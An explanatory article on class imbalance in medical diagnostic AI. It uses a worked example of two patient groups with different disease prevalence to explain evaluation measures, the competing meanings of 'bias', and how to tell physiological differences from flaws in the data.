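# Class imbalance from real physiological differences between patient groups, and whether it counts as bias

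## How a diagnostic model learns, and what imbalance means

Some diseases are more common in one group than in another for physiological reasons, such as differences in hormones or skin pigment. An accurate sample of patients is then imbalanced. Heart disease datasets include more men than women, and collections of skin cancer images show mostly light skin, though these patterns may not be entirely physiological. Developers use such data to train diagnostic models, which are programs that estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease from the patient's measurements or images. A model trained on an imbalanced sample can work less well for the smaller or less affected group, even when the sample describes the population correctly. People who work on these models disagree about whether that counts as bias and what developers should do about it.

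By March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,400 medical devices that use artificial intelligence, including 331 in 2025, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Most are in radiology.

### From labelled patients to a risk

Developers train a diagnostic model on data from past patients. Each patient's data includes predictors, which are things a doctor could measure before the diagnosis (age, blood values, the pixels of a scan), and a label, "ill" or "healthy", which records the diagnosis. People supply the labels. According to the FDA's glossary of digital health terms, the algorithm then trains on its own.

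The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, a handful in a simple regression and often millions in a neural network. It takes in a patient's predictors and gives out a number between 0 and 1, the patient's estimated risk. To train it, a developer needs a penalty, called the loss, that grows as the estimated risk moves away from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. An ill patient with an estimated risk of 0.9 costs 0.11. An ill patient with an estimated risk of 0.1 costs 2.30. The computer then searches for the adjustable numbers that make the average over all *n* training patients as small as possible:

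average loss = (loss of patient 1 + loss of patient 2 + … + loss of patient *n*) / *n*

This standard way of training is called empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means average loss, not the risk of disease. *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) describes it as a widely adopted framework for deep learning. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, use it as their baseline for predicting which heart failure patients will die in hospital.

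An average gives each patient the same weight, so it gives each group a weight equal to its size. With two groups, A and B, one can sort the terms of the sum and write:

average loss = (A's share of patients × average loss in A) + (B's share of patients × average loss in B)

Neural networks train in small steps, each shifting the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that lowers the average error fastest. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, shows that a group's contribution to each step is proportional to its share of the sample. Large errors on a small group's patients still affect the formula, but the group's small share reduces their effect. This need not hurt anyone if the same formula is best for both groups, because the model can then learn what it needs for the small group from the large group's data.

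The share of ill patients in the training data also affects the model's risk estimates. A model with no predictors must give every patient the same risk *p*. If a share π of the training patients is ill, the average loss is −π ln *p* − (1 − π) ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals π. If 1% are ill, for example, the best single estimate is 1%. Predictors then raise or lower the estimate for individual patients. A low estimate for a rare disease is therefore not evidence that training has gone wrong.

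### From a risk to a decision

Before a doctor can act on a model's score, someone has to set a decision threshold, the score at or above which a patient is called positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain this choice in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A surgeon can use that estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery.

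Suppose a woman's risk of malignancy is *p*. Advanced surgery benefits her if the tumour is malignant and harms her if it is benign, so it helps on average when *p* × benefit is larger than (1 − *p*) × harm. The two sides are equal when *p*/(1 − *p*) = harm/benefit. Specialists often recommend a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which makes this ratio 1 to 9. Adopting it means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable, which means accepting anywhere from nineteen false alarms per cancer down to three for every two cancers. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold should come from medical arguments of this kind and not from a search for the value that maximises some statistic. Using a threshold of 50%, as is standard in machine learning, means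 treating a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

### Measuring how well the model does

A later study tested ADNEX on 894 women who all had a tumour, which was malignant in 434 of them. In the table, "ill" therefore means malignant and "healthy" means benign. The threshold is 10%.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (risk of 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Negative (risk below 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
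| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of a group that has the disease, here 434 of 894, or 49%. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as positive, 414 of 434, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as positive, 164 of 460, or 36%. Each of these two rates uses a single column of the table. The positive predictive value uses a row, because it is the share of patients classified as positive who are ill, 414 of 578, or 72%.

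Whether a measure comes from a column or a row matters a great deal when prevalence differs. Sensitivity is calculated only from ill patients and the false positive rate only from healthy ones, so neither depends on the ratio of ill to healthy. The positive predictive value is calculated from both groups and does depend on that ratio. Suppose ADNEX kept its sensitivity and false positive rate in a clinic where only 5% of tumours are malignant. Of 1,000 women, 50 would have a malignant tumour, and the model would flag about 48 of them, along with about 339 of the other 950. Its positive predictive value would fall from 72% to 12%, even though the model and threshold were unchanged. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, also warns that predictive values fluctuate from one cohort to the next.

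Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, also depends on prevalence. It is 79% in the table. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* gives the example of a model that classifies everyone as low risk. If 1% of patients are ill, that model is 99% accurate but finds none of the ill patients.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports these measures for a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Across the patient subgroups that the researchers discovered, prevalence ranged from 8% to 61%, accuracy from 61% to 92%, and sensitivity from 10% to 98%. Differences in prevalence may explain some of the spread in accuracy, but the paper concludes that prevalence alone cannot explain the disparities. This is correct in the sense that having fewer ill patients in a subgroup does not by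 itself lower the share of them that a model finds. However, the model may have learned to predict lower risks for subgroups with less disease, in which case prevalence would have affected sensitivity through training.

Two further measures use the risks themselves, without a threshold. The first is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The 434 ill and 460 healthy women form 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX gave the ill woman the higher risk in about 91% of them, an AUROC of 0.91. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100 would not change it, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

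The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 10% of the patients given a 10% risk are ill. ADNEX did less well on calibration. Its risks for the 894 women added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, which is 23% more. A model can also be calibrated across all patients but miscalibrated in every group, if its risks are too low in one group and too high in another and the errors cancel. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues mention separate calibration plots for subgroups as one way to assess fairness.

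### Two imbalances under one name

"Class imbalance" has a settled meaning in medical statistics. The glossary of the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, defines it as unequal numbers of people with and without the outcome. This definition does not refer to patient groups. In practice, the rarer label is usually "ill".

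"Class imbalance" can mean something else in software documentation. Amazon Web Services' *Class Imbalance (CI)*, a page on a tool for checking data sets, uses the term to mean that one group supplies fewer training cases than another. The tool computes (*n*<sub>a</sub> − *n*<sub>d</sub>)/(*n*<sub>a</sub> + *n*<sub>d</sub>), where *n*<sub>a</sub> and *n*<sub>d</sub> are the sizes of the two groups. The formula doesn't include labels, so a data set with groups of equal size scores 0 even if 99% of its patients are healthy.

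Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, distinguish two ways that patient groups can be unequal. Prevalence imbalance means that the share of ill patients differs between groups. Group-size imbalance means that one group supplies far more patients than another. Either can occur without the other, and their simulations vary each one separately. To create prevalence imbalance, they keep both groups at 3,000 people and cut the number of ill people in group B from 1,500 to 30, replacing them with healthy people. To create group-size imbalance, they keep half of each group ill and shrink group B from 3,000 people to 60, while enlarging group A to keep the total at 6,000.

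Statisticians use "class imbalance" to mean that one label is much rarer than another. This can happen without prevalence imbalance or group-size imbalance. For example, if two groups are the same size and 2% of each is ill, the label "ill" is still rare.

Medical data sets can have uneven numbers of patients across groups, uneven numbers of cases across labels, or both. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted twelve data sets by the kinds of imbalance in them. They found only the first kind in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, only the second in a set of clinical notes, and both in CheXpert, another X-ray collection. When they divided CheXpert's 167,093 training images by group and label, the largest combination had 51,606 images and the smallest had 506.

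The word "prevalence" can also be confusing in this literature. Kumar and Rose use it to mean a group's share of the population, whereas in epidemiology it means the share of a group that has the disease.

### Ten thousand people and one test

An invented example has both imbalances at once. Researchers draw a random sample of 10,000 people from a population. Group A supplies 8,000 of them, and 20% of these have a certain disease. Group B supplies 2,000, and 5% of these have it. The difference in prevalence is physiological, and every label is correct. Group and label together divide the sample into four cells:

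| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Group B | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 | 17% |

A cell's share of the sample is the group's share of the sample multiplied by the share of that group with the label. Ill people in group B therefore make up 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, of the sample. Group A is four times as large as group B and has four times the prevalence, so it has sixteen ill people for each one in group B. Removing either imbalance lowers the ratio to four. Equal groups of 5,000 with the original prevalences would include 1,000 ill people from A and 250 from B, while the original group sizes with a prevalence of 20% in both would give 1,600 and 400.

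Each person also takes a test that gives a single number, the test score. Scores among the ill follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores among the healthy follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. Both curves are the same in groups A and B, so the disease raises scores by the same amount on average in each group. The curves for the ill and the healthy overlap, so no threshold on the score separates them without error. To predict the disease, a developer can use the test score alone or together with the person's group.

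Everyone in the population had the same chance of entering the data, and the sample has the same make-up as the population in which doctors will use the model, which Collins and colleagues describe as ideal for training data. The sample also isn't imbalanced under the definitions that Yang and colleagues use, which require some groups or labels to be scarce in training but as common as the others when the model is in use. Here the clinic will be just as lopsided as the sample. Standard training will nonetheless give the ill people of group B one hundredth of the total weight, and the resulting model will determine which of them get a diagnosis. Is anything here biased, and if so, is it the data, the model or the way doctors use it?

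## Meanings of "bias", and what each says about an accurate but lopsided sample

Whether an accurate but lopsided sample is biased depends on what one compares it with. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. In the US, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both professions show a statistical bias. Deciding whether either shows a moral bias also requires a moral standard and facts about how people enter the profession.

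Writers on medical AI measure bias against at least five standards: the true value of a quantity, the makeup of a population, a learning algorithm with no assumptions of its own, equal treatment of groups, and fairness. The sample of 10,000 people meets some of these standards but not others.

### Statistical bias, and why it needs a target

An estimator is a method for calculating a number from a sample. Its statistical bias is the difference between its average result over repeated samples and the true value. If the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of 10,000 people and calculated the share of ill people in each, the results would average 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 5% = 17%. This is the true prevalence in the population, so the bias is zero.

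The same 17% is 12 percentage points too high as an estimate of the prevalence in group B, and 3 points too low for group A. A larger sample would not help, because its result would only settle closer to 17%. An estimate can be called unbiased only for a specific quantity, and "the prevalence" here could mean the prevalence in A, in B, or in both groups combined. The mistake is easy to avoid if the data record each person's group, since the shares of ill people within A and within B are unbiased estimates for those groups.

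An estimate can be unbiased for a group and still be too imprecise to be much use to a doctor. Suppose a model detects 60% of ill people in both group A and group B, and researchers estimate this sensitivity as the share of ill people in their sample whom the model called positive. The estimate is right on average for both groups, but in any single sample it can be off by chance, typically by about the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 / number of ill people sampled from that group).

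| | Ill people in the sample | Standard error of the sensitivity | Range that holds 95% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,600 | 0.012 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Group B | 100 | 0.049 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

Group B has one sixteenth as many ill people, so its estimate is four times as uncertain. To match group A's precision, the researchers would need 1,600 ill people from group B. At a prevalence of 5%, they would have to sample 32,000 people from group B, or 160,000 at random from the whole population.

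Group B's two thousand people are enough to measure how common the disease is. The standard error of the group's prevalence is 0.49 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.45 points for group A. But only the hundred people in group B who have the disease can be used to measure how often the model detects it.

The researchers could also pool the groups. If they knew that sensitivity was the same in both, they could estimate it from all 1,700 ill people, with a standard error of 0.012 and no bias for either group. If they pooled the groups to estimate prevalence, the estimate would be off by 12 percentage points for group B. Pooling is right when the groups are alike in the quantity being estimated, but whether they are alike is usually what the researchers are trying to find out.

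Sometimes pooling gives a more accurate estimate despite its bias. If the data included only three people from group B, the pooled figure of 17% would on average be closer to group B's true rate (in squared error) than the share of ill people among those three. With four or more people, group B's own figure is better. Danks and London note that statisticians often choose a biased estimator on purpose because it varies less on small samples.

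### Sampling bias, and groups that stay small in a perfect sample

Sampling bias occurs when some people in the target population are more likely than others to be included in the data, in a way that distorts the result. The running example has no sampling bias because everyone had the same chance of being included.

Whether a sample counts as biased also depends on the population it is meant to represent. Danks and London describe a self-driving car whose training data all come from Pittsburgh. The data may be unbiased for driving in Pittsburgh but biased for driving in the US as a whole. Similarly, the sample of 10,000 would misrepresent a clinic where half the patients came from group B, because 12.5% of that clinic's patients would be ill, compared with 17% of the sample.

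Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, treat sampling bias as one cause of a wider problem, representation bias. They define representation bias as a sample that under-represents part of the population, with the result that the model works less well for some of the people it is used on. Another cause is that a group is small. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a perfect sample of those adults contains 5% pregnant people, and Suresh and Guttag expect the model to be less robust for them because it has less data to learn from. An earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, states formally that representation bias can occur even when the training data and the population have identical distributions, and so there is no selection bias. It also allows the scarce part of the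 data to be a label, so the 100 ill people of group B could count as under-represented both by group and by label.

This is reasoning, not an experimental result, and the definition has a weakness. Group B makes up 20% of both the population and the sample, so the sample doesn't under-represent it in the usual sense. Suresh and Guttag must mean that the group is too small for the model to learn from, which depends on the number of people at least as much as on their share. For example, 5% of a million adults is 50,000 people, which may be enough for most purposes.

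"Representative" has the same double meaning. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a "foundational yet ambiguous word". It can mean that a sample mirrors the population, or that it covers each group well enough. The sample of 10,000 mirrors the population but may not cover each group well enough. Neither kind of representativeness guarantees a fair model. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024), strategies that selected training data to make the resulting classifier fair often over-sampled the majority group.

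### The learner's own preferences

Computer scientists also use "bias" to mean a learning program's preference for one formula over another that fits the training data equally well. Every learning program needs such preferences because no data set contains every possible patient. Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a program without them could classify only the cases it had already seen. This is now called inductive bias, and the term does not imply a fault.

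In the running example, one such preference is the developer's choice to use the test score alone or with the person's group. A model that uses the score alone has a built-in assumption that people with the same score have the same risk. That is false here because the groups have different odds of illness before the test, 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 19 in group B. A score of 2 is 7.39 times as common among ill people as among healthy people in both groups, so it raises the odds to 1.85 in group A and 0.39 in group B. The correct risks are therefore 65% and 28%, but a score-only model gives 60% for both groups, which is the risk at that score in the pooled population.

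Suresh and Guttag use the term aggregation bias for this use of one model for groups in which the same measurements imply different outcomes. They add that it can persist even if the groups are equally represented. In the running example, with 5,000 people from each group, the score-only model would give everyone with a score of 2 a risk of 51%, which is still wrong for both groups.

Inductive bias is a property of the learner, so the term does not apply to the sample. But the sample affects how much harm a wrong assumption does and to whom. The pooled figure of 60% is off by 5 percentage points for group A and by 32 for group B, because group A makes up most of the patients and nearly all of the ill ones.

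### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

Since a model can do worse for a group through bad luck in the draw, through a wrong assumption, or because the disease is hard to predict, it helps to measure these separately. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) repeats the definitions of Kohavi and Wolpert, which it describes as the most widely used for classifiers. They imagine training the same program on every possible training set of a given size:

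- Bias is how far the program's average guess is from the target.
- Variance is how much the guess "bounces around" from one training set to the next.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply this split to each patient group. They prove that a group's average error is the sum of the three parts, so the gap between two groups is the sum of three differences:

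gap = | (noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B) |

More patients reduce the variance, and a more flexible model reduces the bias. Only new measurements reduce the noise, because it comes from unmeasured factors that affect the outcome.

One can calculate the parts for the running example. Suppose a developer uses a decision threshold of 50%. The best possible rule uses both score and group. The table gives its error rate as noise and the extra errors of a score-only model as bias. (For yes-or-no predictions the exact terms in Chen and colleagues' theorem include correction factors, and the table shows the net effect.)

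| | Noise | Extra errors from leaving out the group | Total for a score-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 11.21% | 0.07% | 11.28% |
| Group B | 4.05% | 1.51% | 5.56% |

Variance is close to zero because 10,000 people are more than enough to fit a formula with two predictors. It would be much larger for a neural network that had to learn what a disease looks like from 100 images.

The wrong assumption causes about twenty times as many extra errors in group B as in group A. Yet group B has the lower error rate overall, because few of its members have the disease, which leaves less room for mistakes. If only missed cases are counted, the best possible rule does worse in group B, where it misses 68% of ill people, compared with 38% in group A. The score-only model misses 42% in both. So a model that is biased by this definition finds more of group B's ill people than the best possible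 rule does, but it also raises more false alarms. Adding patients would not close the gap between 38% and 68%, because it is a difference in noise. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if noise differs between groups, nobody can expect to equalise the errors without new information unless they accept more bias or variance than the best possible model has.

Their experiments show how the parts combine in real data. They first predicted whether 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 39% of the men who did and 45% of the women who did. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 shrank the gap in missed cases by 40%, so much of the original gap was due to variance. By extrapolating the trend, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed cases and 8 in false alarms. One of their methods estimated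 noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. As in the running example, the group with fewer positive cases, here women, had fewer errors in total but a larger share of its positive cases missed.

Chen and colleagues also used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 71%. Hispanic and Black patients died at nearly the same rate (10.3% and 10.9%), but the model's error rates for them were very different. Neither a group's size nor its death rate was enough to predict how well the model would perform for that group. In preliminary work, the researchers tried fitting a separate model for each group. This removed one kind of bias but increased variance, because each model had fewer patients to learn from, and errors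 rose in every group they compared.

Even within this literature, "bias" sometimes refers to noise, which statisticians contrast with bias. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on variance in fair classification, treats noise as error that no modelling choice can reduce, and notes that people commonly call it "label bias", where "bias" suggests discrimination.

### Systematic difference in treatment

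Device standards use a different definition. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Treatment includes perception, observation, representation, prediction and decision. The August 2025 draft of ISO 24971-2, which covers risk management for medical devices that use machine learning, adopts this definition word for word.

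An accurate model for the running example is biased in this sense, because it systematically gives people with a score of 2 a risk of 65% in group A and 28% in group B. Whether the sample is biased is less clear, because the definition covers both people and groups. Representation counts as treatment, and group A has four times as many people in the data as group B, but the researchers gave every person the same chance of being included.

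This definition is too broad to be an accusation, and the standards bodies don't mean it as one. The 2021 report, in a passage that the law firm Michalsons quotes, says some bias is necessary for a system's objectives. Such bias is desired, while bias that isn't necessary for them is unwanted.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, takes the same approach in its glossary *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (N67, proposed in 2021 and finalised in 2022). The glossary cautions that "bias" in this definition is not a synonym for "unfair", and uses leukaemia as an example to distinguish wanted from unwanted bias. The forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) still relies on N67 for its terms.

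Leukaemia is a useful example because its types differ so much by age. Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia mostly affects children, and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia mostly affects older adults. To be right, a device has to treat a six-year-old child and a seventy-year-old man differently, rating the chronic disease as far less likely in the child. If the same device missed more leukaemias in one ethnic group because its developers had few blood samples from that group, that difference would not serve the device's purpose.

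The two are harder to tell apart from a device's outputs alone. ISO's draft suggests testing a diagnostic system for demographic bias by submitting a patient's record and a synthetic copy with the race, age or gender changed, then comparing the results. In the running example, changing "A" to "B" at a score of 2 lowers the risk predicted by an accurate model from 65% to 28%, which looks like bias. The score-only model passes the test because it predicts 60% both times, yet it overstates the risk for group B by 32 points. The draft acknowledges that some conditions depend on demographics. Suresh and Guttag similarly say that predictions independent of group may suit hiring but not medicine, where gender and race can matter for understanding a patient's symptoms. The test can show that a system's results depend on demographics, but someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they should.

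### Unfairness, and two medical reviews that disagree

In ordinary speech, "biased" usually means unfair. Danks and London call this moral bias, a deviation from a moral norm. The sampling doesn't look unfair, since the researchers gave everyone the same chance of being selected. But the use of the resulting model may be. A doctor can tell patients from group A that the model finds about 60% of cases, give or take 2 points. For patients from group B, the margin is 10 points either way. The data can't show whether they have a complaint, because that depends on how much harm the uncertainty does and whether someone could have reduced it at a reasonable cost.

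Medical authors differ on whether to separate this question from the statistical one. Norori, Hu and colleagues (2021) separate them in *Addressing bias in big data and AI for health care*. They define statistical bias as a data set's failure to reflect the true distribution of the population, and social bias as inequities that may lead to worse outcomes for some groups. By these definitions, the sample of 10,000 has no statistical bias, but a model trained on it might contribute to social bias.

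Their "statistical bias" is closer to what statisticians call sampling bias, since it describes a data set rather than an estimator. They also don't apply the distinction consistently. Their simplest example of training on biased data is a set of images that are 80% healthy and 20% diseased, which could be exactly the right mix for the clinic.

In *Bias in medical AI*, Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) define bias broadly, as any instance, factor or prejudice that drives an algorithm to produce "differential or inequitable outputs and outcomes". Read literally, the "or" means that outputs only have to be differential to count, so the correct risks of 65% and 28% would be a product of bias. Cross and colleagues also call imbalanced sample sizes, by which they mean insufficient ones, perhaps the most straightforward form of data bias. They explain that a model with too few patients from a group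 tends to fall back on average trends instead of making informative predictions for that group.

They also reject the physiological defence. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is more common in non-Hispanic white people and looks different on dark skin, but in their view this "should not justify the exclusion" of darker-skinned patients from the benefits of automated detection. This argument would apply even if the images were a perfect random sample of the patient population.

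*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset* (2025) uses an even stricter, causal criterion. A difference in prevalence between groups is enough to violate its unbiased condition.

### Is the dispute only about words?

The two sides may disagree only about the word "bias". One way to check is to have each side state its view without the word. Norori and colleagues would say that the data in the running example reflect the population. Cross and colleagues would say that there may be too few ill people from group B for useful predictions. Both statements can be true, and each side could accept the other's. Danks and London consider it uninformative to say only that an algorithm is biased, because this leaves out which norm the algorithm deviates from, by how much, and whether the deviation is objectionable.

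Part of the dispute is verbal, but the wrong label can lead people to the wrong remedy. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague finds that his hiring model rates few women as suitable. He adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the human ratings he uses as labels are skewed. Both could have said that their data were biased against women. The same logic applies when error is split into variance, bias and noise. New patients help if the error comes from variance, and do little otherwise.

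Whether data are called biased also matters for manufacturers, because ISO's draft asks them to check that training data are free of unintended bias and to evaluate some of the remaining risks for unwanted bias. A manufacturer that calls its lopsided data unbiased because they match the population may not check how well the device works for group B, which is what matters for safety.

Avoiding the word "bias" would not settle whether the developer should collect more data. Suppose everyone accepts that the sample is accurate, that the model's sensitivity for group B is uncertain by 10 percentage points either way, and that recruiting 32,000 people from group B would reduce this to 2. Someone who thinks a study should give each person an equal chance of being included will say the developer has already done enough, while someone who thinks it should give each group an equally reliable test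 will say the developer should recruit them.

Meeting one standard can also mean giving up another. Danks and London argue that developers may sometimes do well to train on statistically biased data so that the system meets a moral standard. If the researchers drew 5,000 people from each group, they would have 250 ill people from group B instead of 100, and the standard error of its sensitivity would fall from 0.049 to 0.031. They would have 600 fewer ill people from group A, and its standard error would rise from 0.012 to 0.015. The share of ill people in the data would drop to 12.5%, 4.5 points below the true prevalence. The researchers could correct that figure by weighting, since they know how much more often they sampled group B, but weighting would not restore the precision lost for group A.

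## Telling physiological differences from flaws in the data

In the example of 10,000 people, group B's lower prevalence is assumed to be physiological. With real data, developers have to find out why prevalence differs. If a dataset shows a disease in 20% of one group's patients and only 5% of another's, the cause could be hormones. Ill people from the second group may also seldom reach the clinic, or doctors may tend to miss the disease in them. Each of these could produce the same figures, but they call for different responses.

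### Three ways that groups can differ

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, analyse this problem for medical images by asking what even a perfect model would learn from a given data set. The answer depends on three kinds of difference between groups. A disease may be more common in one group (a prevalence difference), look different from group to group (a presentation difference), or be diagnosed or recorded by different criteria (a labelling difference, which Jones and colleagues call an annotation disparity).

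Each kind can be legitimate or a flaw, and they give an example of both:

| Difference | Legitimate | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups have unequal access to dermatology clinics, which distorts how common skin cancer seems to be in each |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Hospitals in different places send patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
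| Labelling | Doctors consider a patient's age when they decide whether a CT scan shows osteoporosis or a similar disease | Software that labels X-rays from written reports is less accurate in one language than in another |

Age will still be a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease in the hospital where doctors use the model, so Jones and colleagues want the model to pick up signs of age from the brain scan. If it can't, they suggest that developers may need to supply the age separately. By contrast, when access to dermatology is unequal, a model trained on the clinic's patients would learn the wrong prevalence for some groups, and would over- or underdiagnose them where access was equal.

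Poor access distorts the prevalence seen in a dataset only if it affects ill and healthy people differently. If a group's members came to the clinic half as often whether or not they had skin cancer, the group would supply fewer patients, but the share with cancer would stay the same. If they came only when a mole looked alarming, the share with cancer would be higher in the data than in the group as a whole.

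The ultrasound example is harder to repair. Where doctors refer patients late, the disease looks more advanced, and a model can learn to associate the marks left by a particular scanner with a particular stage. Jones and colleagues doubt that anything other than better data can fix this in general. (Referral also affects who appears in heart disease data.)

In the osteoporosis example, two people with the same features on a scan can get different diagnoses because one is older. This is sound medicine because the older person is more likely to have the disease. But a model that learns this practice will suit only hospitals whose doctors use the same criteria.

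Later papers have proposed similar schemes. *CIPHER* (2026), for example, lists four causal pathways for chest X-rays. Its "prevalence bias" arises when group membership affects which patients' data are available, so it resembles the dermatology example more than the Alzheimer's one.

### The "no-bias" criterion

Jones and colleagues divide an image into two parts. *X*<sub>Z</sub> is what the disease causes, such as a tumour. *X*<sub>A</sub> is what reveals the patient's group, such as skin pigment. With *Y* as the label, a data set meets their "no-bias" criterion if

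P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>, *X*<sub>A</sub>) = P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>)

In words, the signs of group membership give no further information about the label once the visible signs of disease are known. (The original formula also has a term for how patients enter the data, which can be omitted if they enter at random.) *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) uses the same condition to define an "unbiased distribution".

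In the running example, *X*<sub>Z</sub> is the test score and *X*<sub>A</sub> is the person's group. The example fails this criterion only because prevalence differs between the groups. At a score of 2, the left side of the equation is 65% for group A and 28% for group B, while the right side is 60% for everyone. If 20% of each group had the disease, a score of 2 would mean a risk of 65% for everyone, and the criterion would hold.

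A real biological difference therefore violates the criterion just as a flaw in the data does. Jones and colleagues accept this, and say that using information about a patient's group is not always inappropriate. Like the device standards, they use "bias" for something that may be harmless or even desirable, and they leave the question of whether it is harmful to a second step.

### Two histories behind the same records

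That second step can't rely on the data alone. Suppose group B's 2,000 records, 100 from ill people and 1,900 from healthy people, came from a clinic instead of a random sample. One possible explanation is that 5% of group B has the disease and everyone is equally likely to visit the clinic.

In another history, the disease is as common in group B as in group A, at 20%. The clinic's area has 2,375 people from group B, and 475 of them are ill. All 1,900 healthy people come in for a check-up, but only 100 of the ill people do, because the disease makes travel difficult. If those 100 are typical of the 475, the test scores will look the same as in the first history.

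The correct predictions differ between the two histories even though the records are identical. For someone from group B with a score of 2, the risk is 28% in the first history. In the second, it is 65% across the whole of group B, and a model trained on the clinic's records would predict less than half of that. More records from the same clinic would not help, so the developer would need information from elsewhere, such as a survey of people who never visit the clinic.

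A labelling flaw can leave more evidence in the data. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 people were ill and doctors recorded 300 of them as healthy. About 16% of the people recorded as healthy would then have scores typical of the ill, and a careful researcher would notice too many high scores. But to conclude that the labels were wrong, the researcher would have to assume that healthy people have similar scores in both groups. Without that assumption, the high scores could reflect a presentation difference.

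Jones and colleagues argue that opposing causal explanations can always fit the same training data. Any method for measuring or reducing bias therefore depends on assumptions about causes and on ethical judgements about which causes a model may reflect. They call this "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, under which no model can do best in every possible setting.

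### Would the difference remain in an unbiased setting?

Jones and colleagues suggest separating the legitimate cases from the flaws by imagining an unbiased setting in which doctors use the model, and asking whether the path from group to label would still exist. In that setting, age would still affect the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but unequal access to dermatology would be gone. They call this guide simplistic and also ask whether a biological mechanism is known and whether a medical ethicist would consider it appropriate to use information about the group.

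The test's main weakness is the word "unbiased". Unequal access will probably continue from one year to the next, so the path would remain in most clinics where doctors might use the model. It disappears only in a hypothetical clinic, which we can't imagine without first deciding which differences are flaws.

Suppose one group has more lung disease because its members live beside busy roads. The cause is social and arguably unjust, but the patients really are ill more often, and a model that didn't account for this would underestimate their risk. For prediction, whether a difference is biological or social matters less than whether it is real among the patients doctors will use the model on.

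Passing the test also doesn't mean that a model works well for everyone. Jones and colleagues consider standard training likely to be appropriate for differences in breast density, because those differences will persist. But they add that when a disease presents differently across groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them. Results can also be unequal when a difference in prevalence is legitimate. In the running example, even the best possible rule misses more of group B's ill people at a threshold of 50%.

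Real data sets may also contain both legitimate and illegitimate paths. In 2023, Jones and colleagues knew of no image analysis method that could handle both together.

### Chest X-rays with more or fewer women

Chest X-rays offer a way to check a supposed physiological cause. Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed, and radiologists have long known that breast shadows can hide signs of disease or cause confusion. If the shadows also make women's X-rays harder for a model to read, adding more women to the training data would not close the performance gap between the sexes.

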